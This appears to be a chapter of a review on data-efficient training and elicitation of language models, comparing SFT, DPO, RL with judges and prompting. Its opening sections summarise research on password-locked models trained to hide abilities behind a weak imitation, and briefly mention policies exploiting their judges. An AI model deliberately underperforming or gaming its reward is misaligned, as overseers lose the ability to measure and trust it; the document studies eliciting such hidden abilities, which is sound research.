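It is usually hard to tell whether a model has an ability it does not show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability they knew was there. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

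Three of their main tasks required long answers: writing programs, solving mathematics problems and explaining the mistake in a piece of code. On these, SFT on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a complete answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

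Models trained on demonstrations written by the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but stayed below the level they reached with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Narrow coverage did less harm than poor quality. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and the effect even carried over between programming and mathematics. But demonstrations from a field left out of the password training did little to unlock the fields that were included.

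Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without good demonstrations, and two methods worked well. The policy started from its weak answers and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Method | What happened in each round | Rounds | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | The policy wrote 640 answers and learned from the best 64 through SFT | 50 | 32,000 |
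| Iterated DPO | The policy wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and learned from pairs with different rewards | 12 | 26,400 |

Both recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. On mathematics, they did much worse when the policy had learned to imitate Pythia 1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the policy hardly ever wrote a correct solution. A policy that had learned to produce random tokens never improved. SFT on mediocre demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

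One good demonstration could thus replace roughly 30,000 sampled and scored answers. It is not always cheaper, because a difficult demonstration could take an expert hours, while 26,400 judge calls would cost between about 50 cents and $185 at the 2026 prices given earlier. Greenblatt and colleagues used a correctness check, and the larger problem with substituting a judge is that it makes errors. In Wang's experiments, described earlier, the policies had already begun to exploit their judges after 900 to 3,200 scored answers.

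The hidden abilities were probably easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. The researchers had trained the weak behaviour to imitate good answers, which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point. SFT had also hidden the abilities only superficially. In a test with small models, those that had learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock.

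Explaining code mistakes is the closest of these tasks to open-ended writing, but an explanation counted as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, and essays have no reference answer. Good demonstrations should still be efficient for open-ended writing, since they work by showing the model which of its abilities to use. There is less reason to expect the reinforcement learning results to apply there.

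### Prompting and SFT at equal labelling budgets

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared prompting with SFT on a fixed budget. The model, Llama 3 8B, had to decide whether a proposed answer was right, so guessing scored 50%. A correct label cost one unit, and a weak label from a 0.5-billion-parameter model cost a tenth of a unit. In SFT, the model was trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. A variant added two examples with weak labels to every prompt during training and testing.

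The table gives the average accuracy across three tasks with the best division of each budget. The last column shows the share of labels that were weak in that division.

| Budget | Few-shot prompting | SFT | SFT with two examples in the prompt | Weak labels in the best SFT mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | not possible | not possible | |
| 17 | 58% | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| 65 | 58% | 70% | 75% | 100% |
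| 257 | 58% | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 58% | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 58% | 87% | 88% | 0% |

With a budget of 65, the team does better with 650 weak labels than with 65 correct ones, because 65 are too few to train on. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. With a budget of 257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money about evenly. In this mixed regime, the model has learned nearly all it can from weak labels, and correct labels now improve it more. With a budget of 4,097, the quality-dominant regime, the team can afford enough correct labels to do without weak ones.

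The boundaries depend on the task. On a slightly different set of five tasks, using only correct labels worked best once the budget reached about 1,000. In the table, weak labels still make up 30% of the best mix at a budget of 1,025, but they account for only about 4% of the spending.

Few-shot prompting was the only option at the smallest budget, but a larger budget did not improve it. SFT at a budget of 17 was hardly better than few-shot prompting, given margins of error of several points. In tests that combined prompting with SFT, neither the number of examples in the prompt nor the accuracy of their labels mattered much, yet two examples with weak labels raised the accuracy of SFT by up to five points. This suggests that the examples mainly helped the model identify the task.

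The budgets do not include the 8,000 correct labels per task used to train the small model that supplied the weak labels. A general-purpose judge does not need this training, so the omission matters less for RLAIF, provided the judge is accurate enough on the task.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On a yes-or-no version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though its earlier training may have made this test easy. Current models would probably need fewer labels than the table shows. Prompting has also improved, as the earlier results with GEPA show.

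These are classification tasks, so the results do not show how many demonstrations a policy needs to write good essays. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that it may need far fewer, since one complete answer was as useful as many multiple-choice labels. The regimes apply more directly to training a judge, because choosing the better of two answers is also a binary decision. A team with a few hundred expert labels could first fine-tune its judge on thousands of cheap ones. But if the cheap labels share a bias, correcting it may take many expert labels.

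### Demonstrations and preference pairs at equal budgets

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports a similar comparison on tasks that require written answers. It covers more than a thousand fine-tuning runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Each run split a budget of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for the DPO stage that followed.

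With fewer than about 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. As the total grew beyond that, the best mix included a larger share of preference pairs. The mix can matter as much as the total. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs did as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs, which is four times as many examples.

Training on preference pairs alone worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with just a number or a phrase, even when told to work step by step. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it sometimes showed its reasoning but still did not follow the required format. Replacing 1,000 of those pairs with demonstrations fixed the format and improved accuracy substantially. This is probably because DPO discourages large departures from the reference model, which hardly ever wrote in this style. Demonstrations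 first made the style common, and the pairs could then refine it.

These budgets are based on equal costs for a demonstration and a preference label. In early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per preference label for data produced by GPT-4o. For demonstrations written by people, they cite an estimate by Kiela and colleagues (2021) of 50 cents to a dollar each, close to Lee and colleagues' figure of 67 cents for a human preference label. A dollar seems low for a long answer that requires expertise, and a higher price for demonstrations would favour preference pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues tried several price ratios, and with most of them the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and then mainly preference pairs.

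The results on summaries and helpfulness are relevant to open-ended writing, but GPT-4o judged them, and no human ratings confirm the gains. The pairs also came from fixed datasets. The earlier comparisons of online and offline training suggest that labeling the current policy's own answers might yield more from each label.

### Whether a strong model should write or judge

A team with access to a stronger model can have it write demonstrations or judge the policy's answers. In 2023, many open projects used GPT-3.5 to write demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to judge answers. Policies improved substantially after the AI feedback, and developers credited RLAIF. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that improvement came simply from using GPT-4.

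Every method used the same set of user prompts. One group of policies was trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. A second was trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on the rest, using GPT-4 as the judge. A third was trained only with SFT on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 also evaluated the policies by comparing their answers to 805 test prompts with those of an older OpenAI model.

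GPT-4's feedback improved most policies well beyond SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases by more than ten points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When the initial demonstrations also came from GPT-4, its feedback added little or nothing. The same pattern held with Claude in GPT-4's place. The same model served as both judge and evaluator, which should have favoured the policies trained on its feedback, so the result is more convincing.

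A small simulation illustrates one possible reason. It has 100 possible answers ranked by quality, with the teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave better results than training the student on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, all correctly labelled by the judge, because those pairs contained hardly any answers as good as the teacher's.

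This does not fully explain the experiments with language models, in which one answer in every pair came from the model that had written the demonstrations. When that model was GPT-4, the pairs did contain excellent answers. The judge probably preferred GPT-4's answer in most of them, so DPO taught the policy much the same thing as SFT.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that judgements are easier for people to give than demonstrations, but may not take less computation for models. To compare two answers, a model has to read both of them and the prompt, which may take more computation than writing an answer. Even so, Raghavendra and colleagues paid half as much for a judgement as for a demonstration.

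The experiment tested open-ended requests directly, so its result does not have to be extrapolated from a narrower task. It is less clear whether AI feedback always depends on a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues' experiment on helpful dialogue suggested that it does not, since the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3 4B to write short stories with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge, and no stronger model supplied answers or verdicts.

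The policy wrote eight stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character development. The researchers began training with a single criterion and added another every 100 steps. They chose this interval because, when they trained on one criterion alone, overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. The newest criterion made up half of the reward, and the older ones shared the rest.

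Three professional annotators preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 also compared the stories, which let the researchers test each part of the method.

| Form of judgement | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| One score per story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

For stories, comparing responses made a larger difference than introducing the criteria gradually. Gradual introduction mattered more on medical questions, perhaps because a judge can easily score a single answer on criteria such as whether it lists all side effects. Comparing every pair of eight stories on 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts per prompt if the judge considers each criterion separately.

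The 70.5% result is good evidence that a judge can improve an open-ended skill without being stronger than the policy, but it does not show that reinforcement learning was the best way to improve it. The trained policy won only 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained Qwen3 8B and 27.9% with Qwen3 14B, so both larger models still wrote better stories. SFT on their stories might have worked as well with much less computation, but the main comparisons do not include it.

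Sharma and colleagues' result therefore still gives the right baseline when a stronger model is available. A team should first try SFT on that model's answers, or on-policy distillation if it has access to the model's probabilities. Judgements are more useful to a laboratory training the strongest model, because it has no such teacher.

### When judgements work better

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. Motwani and colleagues define it for a single model as

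$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y_{\text{selected}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y)\big].$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of an answer, $y$ is an ordinary answer from the model, and $y_{\text{selected}}$ is the one the same model picks from $N$ of its own. A team can measure the gap before training if it has a trustworthy way to rate a small sample. For stories, the gap was already positive when Qwen3 4B chose between two of its own stories. It increased with $N$ and was larger for Qwen3 8B.

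A simple calculation shows how much a positive gap can improve a policy. Suppose the policy writes a good answer 10% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Half of the accepted answers are then good. If the policy learns to write answers like the accepted ones, its success rate rises to 50%. Each further round multiplies the odds of a good answer by nine, so the rate rises to 90% and then to 99%. After two rounds, the accepted answers would be better training data than demonstrations from someone who writes good answers 60% of the time, but demonstrations from someone who always writes good answers would be better from the start.

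The same calculation shows when judgements are of little use. If the judge accepts 80% of bad answers, one round raises the odds of a good answer by only an eighth, which takes the success rate from 10% to 11%. If the policy writes a good answer once in a million attempts, a round of 640 answers will almost certainly contain none, and a single demonstration would help more than thousands of judge calls. The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. A real policy learns to write the bad answers that the judge accepts, so later rounds would be less successful than calculated.

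The gap may also explain why training a reward model first can work better than training the policy directly on the same pairs. This advantage is surprising because the reward model contains no information beyond its training pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. These include perfect optimisation, and a reward model and policy that can represent exactly the same preferences.

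In their experiments on Reddit summaries, the two routes gave different results. The researchers trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same human preferences. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. This clearly beat DPO on the original pairs, and it also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human labels. Sampling summaries for nearly three times as many prompts hardly helped, so the amount of training data probably doesn't explain the gain.

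Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, so a model can learn the judging rule from fewer pairs. Similarly, checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by the judging rule. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

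Part of this explanation is disputed. A policy trained with DPO can also score answers, but usually less accurately than an ordinary reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that this is not because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In one experiment, such models learned to recognise closed routes through every point of a network without being able to produce them. Judging may still be easier to learn than writing, but that alone does not explain why ordinary reward models score answers more accurately.

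The case for training on judgements rather than demonstrations is strongest when people supply the data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who write demonstrations may lack the time or knowledge to give a detailed answer, yet prefer detailed answers when they compare two. SFT would then teach the policy to imitate the less detailed answers, while preference labels would reward the better ones that annotators could not or did not write. This may explain why RLHF improves on human demonstrations even though AI feedback added little to GPT-4's demonstrations.

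### Data needs and main failures

The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they indicate rough amounts and do not rank the methods.

| Method | Data needed | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | A few examples | 58% accuracy on yes-or-no tasks, at every budget (Mallen and Belrose) | More examples may not help |
| Rewriting the prompt from written feedback | A few thousand sampled answers, with explanations of some failures | GEPA beat GRPO on average with a sixth of the answers | Little help when instructions cannot convey the skill |
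| SFT on demonstrations | From one to a few hundred for an ability the model already has | Most hidden performance recovered (Greenblatt and colleagues); best use of budgets under 1,000 examples (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Poor demonstrations limit the policy |
| SFT on yes-or-no labels | Hundreds to thousands, partly from a cheap labeller | 75% to 88% accuracy as the budget grew from 65 to 4,097 (Mallen and Belrose) | The model learns the cheap labeller's mistakes |
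| SFT, then DPO on preference pairs | Some demonstrations and several thousand pairs | 5,000 well-divided examples matched 20,000 (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Little progress if demonstrations are missing |
| Reinforcement learning with a correctness check | About 26,000 to 32,000 sampled answers | Most hidden performance recovered on two of three long-answer tasks (Greenblatt and colleagues) | No progress if the policy never succeeds |
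| Reinforcement learning with a judge | Criteria, and one or more verdicts on every answer | 70.5% human preference for stories with the starting model as judge (Motwani and colleagues); little gain over SFT on a strong judge's own answers (Sharma and colleagues) | Over-optimisation |
| On-policy distillation | A stronger model's probabilities for the policy's answers | Matched reinforcement learning in a seventh of the steps or fewer | The policy copies the teacher's faults |
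| Internal Coherence Maximization | Unlabelled answers and a description of the task | Labels about as useful as human ones on several tasks | Cannot discover preferences that people have to state |
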